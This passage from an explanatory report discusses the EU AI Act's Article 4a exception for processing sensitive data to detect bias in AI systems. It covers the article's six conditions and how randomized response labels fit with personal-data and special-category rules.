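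The old exception covered only companies that provide high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organizations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may look for bias that could cause discrimination or harm health and safety or fundamental rights, but the extension does not require them to. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting such uses to what is strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that limit.

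Anyone who relies on the exception must meet six conditions, which the new article takes over from the old one:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- The organization limits re-use and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorized people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not send the data to other parties or let them have access.
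- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Randomized response could help an organization meet the requirement for privacy measures. It could also make using true labels harder to justify, if randomized labels would detect the same bias. An organization with few applicants would still have a good argument for using true labels, because randomized labels would often miss a gap that true labels would show.

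The ban on access by other parties could prevent an organization from sending ethnic labels to an outside research partner for an audit. The deletion rule makes it difficult to keep a permanent file of randomized labels, and collecting new ones for every audit would weaken people's privacy.

Randomized labels will usually still be personal data. The law defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). A file that links a randomized label to an applicant's name or ID fits this definition, even if the label is wrong. An auditor needs some such link to compare the labels with the classifier's decisions. Totals for large groups may no longer relate to any identifiable person, in which case they are not personal data.

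It is less clear whether a randomized label belongs to a special category. The restriction applies to data that reveal ethnic origin, and Article 4a does not mention randomized response. A label randomized at ε = ln 3 reveals much less than one randomized at ε = 4.5, and an organization would find it hard to argue that the latter reveals nothing. It is safer to treat the labels as sensitive in both cases, especially if the organization handles the true answers before randomizing them.

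Age and sex are not special categories, so using them does not require the exception, but ordinary data protection rules still apply. Those rules may also change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July 2026 that a separate proposal to amend the EU's general data protection law was still in the legislative process.
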